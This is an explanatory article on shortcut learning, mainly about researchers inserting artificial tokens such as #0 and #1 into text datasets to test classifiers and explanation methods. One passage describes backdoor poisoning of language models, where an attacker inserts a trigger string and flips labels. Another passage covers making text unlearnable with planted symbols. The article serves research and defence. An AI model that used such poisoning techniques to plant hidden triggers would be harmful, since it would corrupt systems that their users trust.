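# Shortcut learning from tokens inserted into training data

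## What is a shortcut, and why would anyone insert one into training data?

Shortcut learning happens when a machine learning system solves a task using an incidental pattern in its training data instead of the content the task is about. Researchers often study it by creating the pattern themselves. For example, they take a dataset of real film reviews, add an artificial word such as #0 or #1 to some of them so that the word indicates the label, and train a neural network on the result. The network usually learns the artificial word, but whether it also learns to judge reviews varies widely. Its accuracy on reviews without an added word falls sharply in some experiments and barely changes in others.

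### How a text classifier learns

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories, called labels. For example, a sentiment classifier takes a film review and outputs probabilities for the labels "positive" and "negative". Its developers train it on reviews that already have labels instead of writing rules for it. The training procedure adjusts the classifier's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs match the labels.

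Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model accepts a fixed list of tokens, called its vocabulary. For each entry, it stores an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the token in all later computation (768 numbers in the standard version of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018). Training adjusts the embeddings along with the other weights. A researcher can also add an entry to the vocabulary. The new token starts with no meaning and acquires one from the training data.

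Most text classifiers start from a model that has already been trained. BERT, for example, first learned to fill in missing words across a very large body of text. Developers then fine-tune it, which means they continue its training on a much smaller labelled dataset.

The training procedure needs a measure of how wrong the network is. For classification, this is nearly always cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6. The loss doesn't depend on how the network arrived at its answer, so a network that weighs the praise in a review gets the same loss as one that detects a giveaway word if both give the correct label the same probability.

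Developers usually split one collection of labelled examples at random into training, validation and test sets, so all three share the same quirks. They fit the weights on the training set, use the validation set for choices such as when to stop training, and keep the test set for a final measurement. In an experiment with inserted tokens, the original validation data are the held-out examples with no inserted tokens, and accuracy on them is the main evidence of whether the network learned the task.

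### What counts as a shortcut

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the usual definition of a shortcut, which is a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under harder test conditions. Its example is a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network easily classified new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes were put in other places, because it had learned to classify them by position.

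At least three rules fit those training pictures: classify by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. *Shortcuts*, an essay in The Gradient by three of the same researchers, points out that the training setup gives no reason to expect a model to use shape. People expect it to because they know the purpose of the exercise.

Geirhos and colleagues sort decision rules by the data on which they work:

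| Kind of rule | Training data | Held-out data from the same source | Data from a changed source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformative rule | fails | fails | fails |
| Overfitted rule | works | fails | fails |
| Shortcut | works | works | fails |
| Intended solution | works | works | works |

This definition leaves open how much the source has to change, and any rule will fail on strange enough data. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021), which used the #0 and #1 tokens, defines a shortcut more narrowly as a decision rule that works on the training distribution and fails when that distribution changes slightly. The alternative is a rule based on the core feature, the content that defines the task, such as the sentiment of a review.

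There is a stricter formal version. Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, split the input into a core part and a spurious part and write $y$ for the target. During training the two parts satisfy

$$z_{\text{spurious}} \not\perp y \mid z_{\text{core}},$$

which means that the spurious part carries information about the target that the core part lacks. During deployment it carries none. Shortcut learning is reliance on the spurious part. Taken literally, this leaves out the stars and moons, where shape settles the label and location has nothing to add. It would also leave out an inserted token that merely agrees with a label the text already makes certain. Experiments with inserted tokens need the looser definition.

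### Spurious correlations, artifacts, overfitting and backdoors

The terminology in this field is inconsistent, and *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) still describes research scattered across competing terms. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic around 1900 but was responding to people's faces. In machine learning, the name is roughly a synonym for shortcut learning. Other terms mean something different, and confusing them leads to wrong conclusions.

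*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, defines a spurious correlation as a correlation in the data between the label and a feature that is irrelevant to the task. In the survey's terms, a shortcut appears only when a model bases its decisions on that correlation. Whether a feature is relevant depends on the task. Water in the background is irrelevant to recognising a waterbird by its body, but it is relevant evidence for identifying the bird's habitat.

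A correlation in training data becomes a shortcut only when a model relies on it. About a fifth of the horse pictures in PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 images, carried a source tag in the corner. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two classifiers that had learned from this collection and scored very well on it. One was a Fisher vector model, an older technique that summarises an image through statistics of its small patches. When the researchers cut the tag out of horse pictures, this model's "horse" decision weakened sharply, and when they pasted a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, its answer changed from car to horse. The other classifier was a deep neural network, and cutting out the tag made almost no difference to it, so it had not learned the shortcut even though the same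 correlation was in its training data.

An annotation artifact is a spurious correlation created by the habits of the people who produced the dataset. The standard example comes from natural language inference, where a system must decide whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise), contradicts it, or does neither. To build the datasets SNLI and MultiNLI, researchers showed paid crowd workers a premise and asked them to write one hypothesis of each kind. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) gave a simple classifier only the hypotheses. The task should be nearly impossible without the premise, but the classifier got about 67% right on SNLI and 53% on MultiNLI, where always choosing the most common label gets about 35%. Hurried workers had often used "no", "never" and "nobody" to write contradictions.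 Some habits may have come from the instructions, since the sample answer in the SNLI guidelines contained the words "animals" and "outdoors", and both became signs of entailment. An individual example with one of these words can still be correctly labeled, but the dataset as a whole is skewed because the words appear disproportionately with one label.

Overfitting is easier to catch than a shortcut. An overfitted network has learned details of its particular training examples, so it does badly on an ordinary test set of held-out examples from the same source. A network that relies on a shortcut can pass the same test because the cue is in the held-out examples too. Dagaev, Roads and colleagues (2021) note in *A Too-Good-to-be-True Prior to Reduce Shortcut Reliance* that no equivalent check exists for shortcuts, because whether a cue is a shortcut depends on all the data the network might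 later be given.

A backdoor trigger is a shortcut inserted by an attacker, who adds it to part of the training data and changes the labels of those examples. In *Mitigating Backdoor Poisoning Attacks through the Lens of Spurious Correlation*, He, Xu and colleagues (2023) describe an attacker who adds the string "mb" to favourable film comments and relabels them as negative. The network then behaves normally on clean text but outputs "negative" wherever "mb" occurs. He, Xu and colleagues treat this as a spurious correlation like the one between negation words and contradiction. Mechanically, it is very close to what researchers do with #0 and #1. But an attacker needs accuracy on clean text to stay high, or the victim will notice. Researchers don't need this, and in some experiments the fall in accuracy is the main result.

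### Why natural shortcuts are hard to study

Film reviews often end with a score, such as "3 out of 10". *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)* (Ross, Marasović and Peters, 2020) introduced a program that searches for small edits that reverse a classifier's decision. The paper's sentiment classifier was 95.9% accurate on reviews from the film site IMDB. In one glowing review, the program changed 7/10 to 4/10 and left all the praise in place, and the classifier's prediction changed from positive to negative.

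The evidence for this shortcut is thinner than the example suggests. To test whether scores mattered more generally, Ross and colleagues looked only at the 902 reviews, out of 5,000, in which the program had changed at most 5% of the text. Scores were among the tokens it replaced most disproportionately. They concluded that when a score is present, the classifier "may ignore the content of the review". Filippova and Ebert (2022) put it more firmly in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, a blog post on the token-insertion work of the same name. They write that "7 out of 10" is enough for a positive prediction even when the rest of the review turns negative. A score is also evidence of what the reviewer thought, so it is debatable how much reliance on it counts as a fault.

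Dataset statistics alone cannot show whether a model relies on a pattern. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) make this point in *UNMASK*, where they report that in MultiNLI the odds of the contradiction label are 2.86 times as high when "never" is present. To test reliance directly, they had a language model rewrite examples to remove each of ten suspicious patterns while keeping the logical relation, then measured how much the classifier's probabilities changed. BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns, and RoBERTa, a close relative with more pretraining, relied on six. Neither model relied on the pattern that pairs "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, although its odds ratio was 10.01.

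Even this kind of test is imperfect, because words like "never" affect a sentence's meaning, and no rewrite can remove one and hold everything else fixed. When Ravuru and Srivastava audited 100 of their rewrites, six had failed to preserve the correct label. Testers also have to know where to look. According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the organisers and participants of the PASCAL VOC competition overlooked the tags on the horse pictures for many years. The deep network that did not need those tags used a different shortcut, recognising aeroplanes partly by the padding at the image border, which was usually plain blue sky. Lapuschkin and colleagues missed this when they inspected the network's decisions by hand, and found it only with an automated analysis of the whole dataset.

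### What an inserted token adds

An inserted token removes most of these doubts. A special token such as #0 occurs nowhere in the source text and has no role in any sentence, so a researcher can add or delete it without changing the content. The researcher also decides how it relates to the label. Bastings and colleagues could therefore test a network on reviews where only the tokens predict the label. Near-perfect accuracy on these reviews means that the network uses the tokens. They wanted to know this so that they could grade salience methods, which score each input token by its importance to a prediction. Otherwise, when a method highlights an odd word, a researcher can't tell whether the method is wrong or the network really uses that word.

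Their datasets are partially synthetic, mixing real examples with copies that contain inserted tokens. A researcher who generates all the data, as with the stars and moons, knows every feature, but the findings may not carry over to real text. A partially synthetic dataset keeps the difficulty of real language, along with its real shortcuts. IMDB reviews with #0 and #1 added still contain ratings such as "3 out of 10", so high accuracy on the original validation data does not prove that a network has learned sentiment in the intended way.

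In images, a patch or a few pixels can replace the token. Dagaev and colleagues drew a line three pixels long in the upper left corner of 30% of their training photographs, red for one class and blue for the other. They then tested networks on three sets of images: one with the line in its usual colour, one with the line in the opposite class's colour, and one with no lines. Text experiments use the same three tests: a shortcut test set, in which every example carries the token and the labels follow it; a conflict test set, in which token and content point to different labels; and the original validation data. *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022) describes changing a single pixel, at the same position in every image of a class, to protect pictures from people who would train on them without permission. This makes the pictures unlearnable data, meaning that a network trains on them successfully but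 then does badly on clean images.

A network does not always learn a planted correlation as a shortcut. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) planted five correlations in sound recordings to test a shortcut detector, and the classifiers learned only four of them as shortcuts. The detector described three of the four correctly and reported the other, the sound of wind, as a continuous sound. It reported no shortcut where a classifier had learned none.

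## How is a dataset with an inserted shortcut built and checked?

A network can fail to learn a correlation that researchers inserted into its training data, so they need to check what it learned before drawing conclusions from it. Bastings and colleagues published a procedure for building the dataset and making this check. They tried it on three English datasets with two labels each. SST2 contains short passages from film reviews, about 20 tokens long on average, and IMDB contains full reviews about ten times as long. Toxicity contains Wikipedia comments, 9% of which are toxic. On each dataset they trained BERT and an LSTM, an older kind of network that processes text one token at a time.

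### Building the modified dataset

The researchers begin by choosing a rule, for example that #0 means label 0 and #1 means label 1, and they add both tokens to the network's vocabulary. Neither token occurs anywhere in the source text, so no existing example can contradict the rule. They then make each synthetic example in four steps:

1. Sample a real example at random from the source data.
2. Choose at random which token to insert or, if the rule is about order, which of two tokens comes first.
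3. Insert the token or tokens at random positions in the text.
4. Set the label as the tokens prescribe, whatever it was before.

An invented example is the positive review "a slow start but a wonderful final hour". If step 2 yields #0, the synthetic example might read "a slow start but #0 a wonderful final hour", and its label is negative. If step 2 yields #1, the label stays positive. The researchers add the synthetic example to the dataset and keep the original, so the training set can contain two copies of the same review that differ only in the inserted token and the label.

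Bastings and colleagues continued until each dataset was 20% larger than its source. If the source has $N$ examples, the synthetic share of the result is

$$\frac{0.2N}{N + 0.2N} = \frac{1}{6} \approx 16.7\%,$$

so the shortcut has a coverage of one sixth. The choice in step 2 does not depend on the text, so the token contradicts the content in about half of the synthetic examples, or one twelfth of the training set. Bastings and colleagues did not tune the figure of 20%. They wanted enough synthetic examples for the network to learn the shortcut, but not so many that its performance on ordinary text would suffer.

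They also built a matching shortcut test set for each modified dataset.

### Three types of shortcut

The simplest shortcut is a single token that determines the label, but natural shortcuts can be more complicated. In the rating "3 out of 10", the 3 means little by itself, and the same words scattered through a review would not be a rating. Bastings and colleagues therefore built two more types, each with its own training set. In the token-in-context type, #0 or #1 determines the label only if another special token, contoken, is also in the text. In the ordered-pair type, the text contains both #0 and #1, and whichever comes first determines the label. The two tokens of a shortcut are never more than 50 tokens apart.

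Applied to the invented review, which is positive in the source data, the three rules work like this:

| Type | Text after insertion | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single token | a slow #0 start but a wonderful final hour | negative | #0 is present |
| Token in context | a slow #0 start but a wonderful contoken final hour | negative | #0 occurs with contoken |
| Token in context, incomplete | a slow #0 start but a wonderful final hour | positive, as before | contoken is missing |
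| Ordered pair | a slow #0 start but a wonderful #1 final hour | negative | #0 comes first |
| Ordered pair, reversed | a slow #1 start but a wonderful #0 final hour | positive | #1 comes first |
| Ordered pair, incomplete | a slow #0 start but a wonderful final hour | positive, as before | #1 is missing |

The two-token types need an extra step, shown in the incomplete rows. Bastings and colleagues inserted only one of the two tokens into some of the ordinary training examples and left the labels unchanged. Without these lone tokens, the token-in-context type would work like the single-token type. Every text with #0 would also contain contoken and have label 0, so a network could ignore contoken and still get every label right.

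The ordered-pair shortcut would still work without lone tokens in the ordinary texts, because both tokens occur with both labels and only their order distinguishes the labels. But any special token would then mark a text as synthetic, and Bastings and colleagues worried that a network might treat the synthetic examples as a separate sort of input. Adding lone tokens to ordinary texts makes the two groups look more alike. This can't be done for the single-token shortcut, because a lone #0 is already the whole shortcut.

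### Checking that the network uses the tokens

The procedure requires two networks of the same architecture, one trained on the modified dataset and one on the source data alone. Both are then evaluated on the shortcut test set.

The network trained on the modified data should get close to 100%. Across nine combinations of three datasets and three shortcut types, the LSTM averaged 99.95%, with a low of 99.8%, and BERT averaged 99.91%, with a low of 99.7%. The networks trained only on source data all got 50%.

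The networks must have used the tokens to get near-perfect scores, because even a network that classified the content perfectly would be right only about half the time if it ignored the tokens.

The 50% scores rule out a different problem, that a classifier could predict the test labels from ordinary training alone. If the inserted tokens had always agreed with the original labels, for example, a good sentiment classifier would have scored well without knowing what the tokens meant, and a high score would not have been evidence of a shortcut. The result is most useful for Toxicity, because a classifier trained on the source data labels most comments as non-toxic and would have scored well above 50% if the test labels had kept the source's proportions. Its score of 50% indicates that the tokens assigned the two labels about equally often.

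Both checks leave open whether the network learned the whole rule. Every text in the shortcut test set contains the complete shortcut, so a network that reacted to #0 and ignored contoken would also get 100%. The training texts that contain only one of the two tokens discourage this, but measuring it would take a test set of such texts. The question matters because Bastings and colleagues later grade salience methods on whether they highlight both tokens.

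The checks also don't show whether the network learned to judge reviews, because every text in the shortcut test set contains a shortcut. Testing this requires the original validation data or a similar unmodified test set.

The checks also don't show that the token decided any particular answer. In about half of the test examples, the token and the content indicate the same label, so the network might have given the same answer without the token. Bastings and colleagues therefore ran a variant in which the inserted shortcut always reversed the original label. This is a conflict test set, on which a network that used only the content would get nearly every example wrong. They report very similar results.

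A high score on the conflict test set alone does not show that a network distinguishes #0 from #1. The network could also score well by predicting the label from the content and flipping it whenever any special token is present. That strategy would get only about 50% on the ordinary shortcut test set, where half of the labels agree with the content, so high scores on both sets rule it out.

Bastings and colleagues report results from a single training run of each network. The checks apply only to the network that was trained, not to the dataset in general, so anyone who repeats the procedure has to repeat the checks too. *A Multi-Grained Self-Interpretable Symbolic-Neural Model For Single/Multi-Labeled Text Classification* (2023) repeated both with a new kind of network, again using 20% synthetic data but placing the inserted tokens next to each other. The scores were 100% and around 50%.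 One of its datasets was CoLA, where the task is to judge whether a sentence is grammatical. Inserting tokens is a less clean intervention there, because a nonsense word in the middle of a sentence arguably makes it ungrammatical, which changes the core feature.

### Earlier designs

In *Interpretations are Useful* (2019), Rieger, Singh and colleagues added "text" to every positive sentence and "video" to every negative one in a film-review dataset, at random positions. They wanted a network with a known fault so that they could test a training method for correcting it. The added words were redundant because they always agreed with the original label. The network scored 56.6% on unmodified test sentences, little better than guessing, which the researchers reported as evidence that it depended on the added words.

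Sippy, Bansal and Weld (2020), in *Data Staining*, changed the labels of reviews instead of inserting tokens into the text. In their illustration, every review that mentions cotton candy is labeled positive, including "This cotton candy ruined my day." In the experiments, they picked two words at random, found all the training reviews that contained both, and gave these reviews whichever label was rarer among them. They then trained five kinds of classifier, from logistic regression to a small neural network, and tested whether explanation methods could recover the two words.

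To check the classifier, they compared it with the rule on held-out reviews that contained the chosen words. They discarded the classifier and started again if it agreed with the rule on fewer than 90% of these reviews. Average agreement was 95%. This standard is looser than the one Bastings and colleagues used, so the classifier could more easily have learned something other than the rule.

The larger difficulty with data staining is that real words co-occur with other words. Suppose "cotton" appears in exactly the same reviews as "candy". Rules based on the two words then give identical labels, so no test on these reviews can show which word the classifier uses. If the researchers chose "cotton" but the classifier uses "candy", an explanation method that correctly identifies "candy" gets no credit.

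Sippy and colleagues dealt with this by repeating the experiment with different random words. In their simplified calculation, the chance that the problem affects one of two competing methods but not the other is 1/4 in a single run, and $1/4^n$ in all $n$ runs. They used five runs for each combination of dataset and classifier, which makes the chance about one in a thousand. Repetition evens out the effect across methods, but every method's score is still too low, so they recommend using the scores for comparisons and not as absolute measures. A special token at a random position avoids the problem, because no word in the source text is correlated with it.

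Bastings and colleagues criticise data staining for giving no strong guarantee that the chosen words are the most important clues. They also describe it as limited to single-token shortcuts, but the published data staining experiments used pairs of words.

In *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging*, Idahl, Lyu and colleagues (2021) proposed a public collection of datasets with planted rules, which they call decoys, and of networks known to have learned them. Developers could use it to test whether explanations help them locate faults. A decoy should be adoptable, meaning that it is common enough in the data and either simpler or much more reliable than the rules already there. It should also be natural, meaning that it could occur in real text and a person reading a few examples would not spot it. Idahl and colleagues object to "text" and "video" as unnatural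 decoys, because "the performances take text the movie to a higher level" is visibly broken English.

In their own example, they only deleted data, removing every negative review that contained the word "movie" from the same film-review dataset. The remaining reviews were unchanged, but "movie" now appeared only in positive ones. A BERT classifier trained on this data correctly classified 47.5% of the test reviews that contained "movie", although the decoy affected fewer than 3.3% of examples.

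To verify that a network has learned a decoy, Idahl and colleagues recommend comparing it with a network trained on the original dataset. If the decoy worked, the network trained with it should perform substantially worse on the original data. This test would have missed the shortcuts in the networks of Bastings and colleagues, which followed the inserted tokens almost without exception but lost at most 0.6 percentage points on unmodified test data, averaged over the three shortcut types. A large drop is therefore good evidence that a network relies on a shortcut, but the lack of one doesn't rule a shortcut out.

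### The choices in any design

Many of these decisions are independent, and some researchers vary them systematically. In *LoRA Users Beware*, Mateos Salles, Goyal and colleagues (2025) studied LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains small added matrices and leaves the pretrained weights fixed. They inserted dates, country names or HTML tags into examples of one class. They varied the share of examples affected in steps from 0 to 100%, the amount inserted from one token to 10% of the text's length, and the position, which was the beginning, the end or a random place. They tested each network on clean text and on text with matching insertions. The table compares this design with the others.

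| Planted words | Coverage | Relation to the original label | Labels affected | Word | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| #0 and #1 | one sixth | overriding | both | new | random |
| "text" and "video" | all examples | redundant | both | existing | random |
| Two random words, with changed labels | texts that already contain both | overriding | one | existing | as written |
| "movie", with negative reviews deleted | under 3.3% | redundant | one | existing | as written |
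| Dates, countries or HTML tags | varied, within one class | redundant | one | existing | beginning, end or random |

**Coverage.** Idahl and colleagues define coverage as the number of examples that contain the decoy divided by the size of the dataset. They pair it with productivity, a measure of predictivity:

$$\text{productivity} = \frac{\text{examples with the decoy that have its most common label}}{\text{all examples with the decoy}}.$$

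In Bastings and colleagues' single-token design, #0 has a coverage of about one twelfth and a productivity of 1. In their ordered-pair design, the presence of #0 alone has a productivity of only about one half, because the order of the two tokens indicates the label.

When very few examples contain the inserted token, overall accuracy can hide the shortcut. Rieger and colleagues made a version of their dataset in which "he" and "she" indicated the label, but only about 2% of the training sentences contained either word. Accuracy on test sentences without these pronouns did not change, so they reported results only for sentences with them.

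If every training text contains an inserted token, the network is never trained on text without one. Its mistakes on clean text could then come from the unfamiliar input as well as from reliance on the token. *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (2021) describes an experiment that addressed this by adding a label-revealing feature to the hypotheses in MultiNLI but masking it in 10% of the training data, so that examples without it would be familiar too.

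A redundant token is closer to most natural artifacts than an overriding one, but reliance on it is harder to prove because a network can reach the right label without it. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, found this problem in an earlier image dataset that showed all birds against sky and all dogs against bamboo. Its creators had assumed that an accurate network must be using the background. Zhou and colleagues trained a network on the same images, and it was highly accurate with the animal alone, with the background alone, and with both.

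Their solution was to weaken the link between the content and the label before inserting anything. They keep each original label with probability $r$ and flip it otherwise. In a task with two labels, a network that doesn't use the inserted feature then has an expected accuracy of at most

$$p^* = \max(r, 1 - r).$$

Any network whose expected accuracy is above the limit must be using the feature. With $r = 1$ the feature is redundant, and with $r = 0.5$ the original content carries no information about the new label. The synthetic examples of Bastings and colleagues correspond to $r = 0.5$. Because a real test set is finite, a network that ignores the feature could beat the limit by luck, but on 1,000 examples with a limit of 50%, its chance of scoring 60% or more is below one in a billion.

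Zhou and colleagues applied this to 12,000 beer reviews. They assigned all the labels at random, then changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones. The network got over 97% right, so it must have been using the articles. But randomising every label destroys the original task, so this experiment can't test whether the network would have learned the content alongside the shortcut. A network could still learn both from the mixed dataset of Bastings and colleagues, because five sixths of the examples keep their original labels.

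Some designs give each label its own token, while others mark only one class. In a user study with IMDB reviews, *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (2021) placed some of its planted words in every positive review and in no negative ones. The absence of such a word is then as informative as its presence. Zhou and colleagues point out that a network may legitimately base a negative prediction on the missing feature, and that earlier evaluations often overlooked this. With more than two labels, researchers can also vary how many have a token. *When Efficiency Enables Shortcuts* (Mateos Salles, 2026) marked one, five or ten classes in image datasets.

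The inserted token can be a new vocabulary entry or an existing word. The drawback of a new entry is that it never appears in real text. Bastings and colleagues allow both, but an existing word can be used only if the data contain no counterexamples. For example, if "not" is to signal the negative label, no positive text may include it.

An existing word also has its own meaning. *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (2022) describes randomising the labels of film reviews and then inserting a word such as "terrible" or "excellent" to match the new label. A network trained only on ordinary reviews already associates "terrible" with negative reviews, so it could plausibly score above 50% on the modified reviews, which would make it a less reliable baseline. Words unrelated to the task reduce this risk. For a task with true and false answers, *DISCO* (2024) used "one two three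 four" for true and "ten nine eight seven" for false.

**Fixed or random position.** *DISCO* put its phrases at the start of the input. A fixed position is easy to implement, but it doesn't show whether the network would recognise the phrase elsewhere. Random insertion removes position as a clue. The choice also depends on the network. Idahl and colleagues note that a bag-of-words model, which registers which words occur but not where, can't learn a decoy based on position. The classifiers in the data-staining experiments used bag-of-words input, so none could have learned the ordered-pair shortcut.

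## Why does accuracy on the original validation data sometimes collapse and sometimes hold?

A network can learn an inserted token and still perform well on the original task. Bastings and colleagues tested their networks on unmodified text and compared them with networks trained only on the source data. The losses below are averages over their three types of shortcut.

| Source dataset | BERT, source data only | BERT, loss with inserted tokens | LSTM, source data only | LSTM, loss with inserted tokens |
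|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 93.1% | 0.6 points | 87.8% | 0.6 points |
| IMDB | 93.5% | 0.2 points | 91.9% | 0.0 points |
| Toxicity | 93.2% | 0.2 points | 92.5% | 0.0 points |

The Toxicity results are weak evidence that the networks learned to classify comments, because a network that labelled every comment as non-toxic would score about 91%. The two sets of film reviews have equal numbers of positive and negative examples, so high accuracy on them means that the networks learned to classify reviews.

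In *Make Text Unlearnable*, Li, Liu and Gao (2023) also fine-tuned BERT on SST2 but got the opposite result. They inserted one symbol into every positive training review and a different symbol into every negative one. BERT fitted this training data but did not learn to classify clean reviews.

Bastings and colleagues put overriding tokens, which set the label whatever the review says, into one sixth of the training examples. Li and colleagues put redundant tokens, which always agree with the review, into all of them. The tokens' coverage and their relation to the review determine which decision rules fit the training data, which explains most of the difference in the results.

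### Which rules fit the training data?

Suppose two researchers each have the same 12,000 film reviews, half of them positive. In this hypothetical example, we assume that a network using a review's content gets 90% of the labels right, and that a network with no useful information guesses and gets 50%. The first researcher copies the design of Bastings and colleagues, leaving 10,000 reviews unchanged and inserting an overriding token into the other 2,000. The token contradicts the content in half of these. The second researcher inserts a redundant token into all 12,000 reviews.

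The table gives the accuracy of three possible decision rules on both training sets and on three test sets. The token agrees with the content in half of the shortcut test set and in none of the conflict test set.

| Rule | Training: overriding token in one sixth | Training: redundant token in all | Original validation data | Shortcut test set | Conflict test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use the token, guess if there is none | 58.3% | 100% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
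| Use the content only | 83.3% | 90% | 90% | 50% | 10% |
| Use the token, or the content if there is no token | 91.7% | 100% | 90% | 100% | 100% |

For example, the content-only rule gets 9,000 of the 10,000 ordinary reviews right. Among the marked reviews, it gets 900 right where the token agrees with the content and 100 right where it doesn't. In total, it gets 10,000 of the 12,000 reviews right, or 83.3%.

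When one sixth of the reviews carry an overriding token, a network has to use both the token and the content to minimize its loss. If it ignores the token, it gets about half of the marked reviews wrong, and if it ignores the content, it has to guess on the 10,000 ordinary reviews. The networks that Bastings and colleagues trained learned to use both.

When every training review carries a redundant token, the first and third rules give the same answer on every training example. They differ only on reviews without a token, and the training set has none, so the data doesn't determine what the network should do with such reviews. A network that judged content perfectly would get 100% on the training set, the same as one that used only the token.

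Of the three test sets, only the original validation data separate the first and third rules, with scores of 50% and 90%.

Real networks can learn rules other than these three, and one trained on fully marked data may learn something from the content. But the network that Rieger and colleagues trained with "text" or "video" in every sentence learned very little from the content.

If the 2,000 marked reviews had redundant tokens, the content-only rule would score 90% in training and the combined rule 91.7%. Learning the token would add only 1.7 points, compared with 8.3 for overriding tokens, because the token would help only with reviews that the network would otherwise misjudge.

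If every training example contains a randomly chosen token that overrides the original label, as in the beer reviews of Zhou and colleagues, the model can't learn the original task from that data, so its accuracy on the original labels will inevitably be poor.

### A symbol in every training text

Li and colleagues wanted to help people make their online writing unlearnable, so that companies could not usefully train classifiers on it. The idea came from *Unlearnable Examples* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2021), which added faint noise to pictures, chosen to make a network's training loss as low as possible. If the noise already brings the loss close to zero, there is little left to reduce by learning the picture itself.

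For text, Li and colleagues first searched each training example for the single word replacement that would lower the loss most. On SST2 and on AG-News, a collection of news articles in four categories, the most effective replacements came from the first round of the search, when the network still had random weights. *To See is Not to Learn* (2026) uses a similar search to choose short strings of trigger tokens for the text that accompanies images.

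These replacements were label-revealing tokens. The program never inserted the same word into more than one class. The five most common words in each class made up 87% of the replacements in positive SST2 reviews, 60% in negative ones, and at least 91% in every AG-News category. In a later, less effective set of SST2 replacements, the two classes shared 36% of their words.

The search takes hours and requires a batch of labelled texts, which an ordinary user doesn't have. Li and colleagues therefore replaced it with symbols inserted by hand, such as "a" for one class and "b" for the other. These worked at the beginning, middle and end of the text. An exclamation mark at the end of positive reviews and an at sign at the end of negative ones worked too, and readers are less likely to notice them.

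BERT's gradient norm, which measures how strongly the training examples push the weights to change, was close to zero after about 250 steps of fine-tuning. By then the loss on the marked reviews was so small that further training on them barely changed the weights.

The same approach works without class labels if a symbol can reveal the answer in some other way. In the SQuAD dataset, the network has to find the answer to a question within a passage. Li and colleagues placed a symbol around the correct answer in the training passages. RoBERTa could then find the answer by locating the symbol, and it did badly on passages without the symbol.

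### When only one class is marked

In another experiment, Li and colleagues inserted the symbol "a" only into AG-News articles in the "World" category. BERT then classified 1.5% of clean World articles correctly, but 93% of clean articles in the other three categories.

Only about a quarter of the training articles carried the symbol, but these were all the World articles and no others, so the symbol's absence also ruled out World. A network that learned this rule would get nearly every clean World article wrong. It would still need the content to tell sport, business and science apart. BERT's results match both predictions.

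"a" is an odd choice because it is one of the most common words in English. If BERT had answered "World" whenever an "a" appeared anywhere, it would have classified many clean World articles correctly. It must have learned a narrower cue, perhaps an "a" in an ungrammatical place.

Huang and colleagues found the same pattern in images. They added the same noise to every bird picture in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The trained network misclassified almost all clean bird pictures, but its accuracy on the other classes changed little. In a larger test, they altered the photographs of 50 people in a face-recognition dataset of 10,575 people. A network trained on this dataset recognised clean photographs of the 50 people 16% of the time, compared with 86% for everyone else.

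The affected people made up less than 0.5% of the identities, so overall coverage is a poor predictor of the harm to a particular class. That harm depends on whether the training data include any unmarked examples of the class.

The network had still learned a good deal about faces from the unaltered identities. When Huang and colleagues tested whether it could tell if two photographs showed the same person, it performed well even for the 50 altered identities, though less well than for the others. It could therefore represent these faces, even though it could not match them to the right names.

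### How many clean examples are enough?

If unmarked examples from every class remain, a network can learn the task from those. To measure how well this works, Li and colleagues first trained on the unmarked examples alone. They then added the marked examples and recorded the change in test accuracy. For comparison, they added the same examples without the marks. The last column below is the difference between the two changes, which is the accuracy lost because of the marks.

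| Dataset | Coverage | Change after adding marked examples | Change after adding the same examples unmarked | Cost of the marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 95% | +1 | +6 | 5 points |
| SST2 | 90% | +1 | +4 | 3 points |
| SST2 | 80% | 0 | +2 | 2 points |
| SQuAD | 80% | −9 | +12 | 21 points |

On SST2, the marked reviews contributed almost nothing but did no harm. Accuracy fell only slightly because BERT needs few reviews to learn sentiment. With 5% of the training data, it came within 6 points of the accuracy it reached with the full set.

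On SQuAD, adding marked passages made the network perform worse than training on the clean 20% alone. Which rules fit the data can't alone explain this, because a network could use the symbol where there is one and read the passage elsewhere. The marked examples evidently interfered with what the network could learn from the clean ones, and Li and colleagues don't explain how.

Huang and colleagues ran a fuller version of the comparison on CIFAR-10. These are their results when every altered picture in a class had the same noise, which is the closest equivalent to a class-specific token:

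| Share of pictures altered | Accuracy, altered and clean pictures together | Accuracy, clean pictures only |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 94.95% | 94.95% |
| 20% | 94.24% | 93.75% |
| 40% | 92.99% | 92.56% |
| 60% | 91.10% | 89.77% |
| 80% | 87.23% | 84.30% |
| 100% | 16.42% | no clean pictures |

Accuracy falls by less than 8 points as the share of altered training pictures rises from zero to 80%, and by about 71 points as it rises from 80% to 100%. At every level, the altered pictures add at most 3 points to the accuracy the network reaches with the clean ones alone. Accuracy collapses at the end because altering the last 20% of the pictures removes the only examples from which the network could learn the task.

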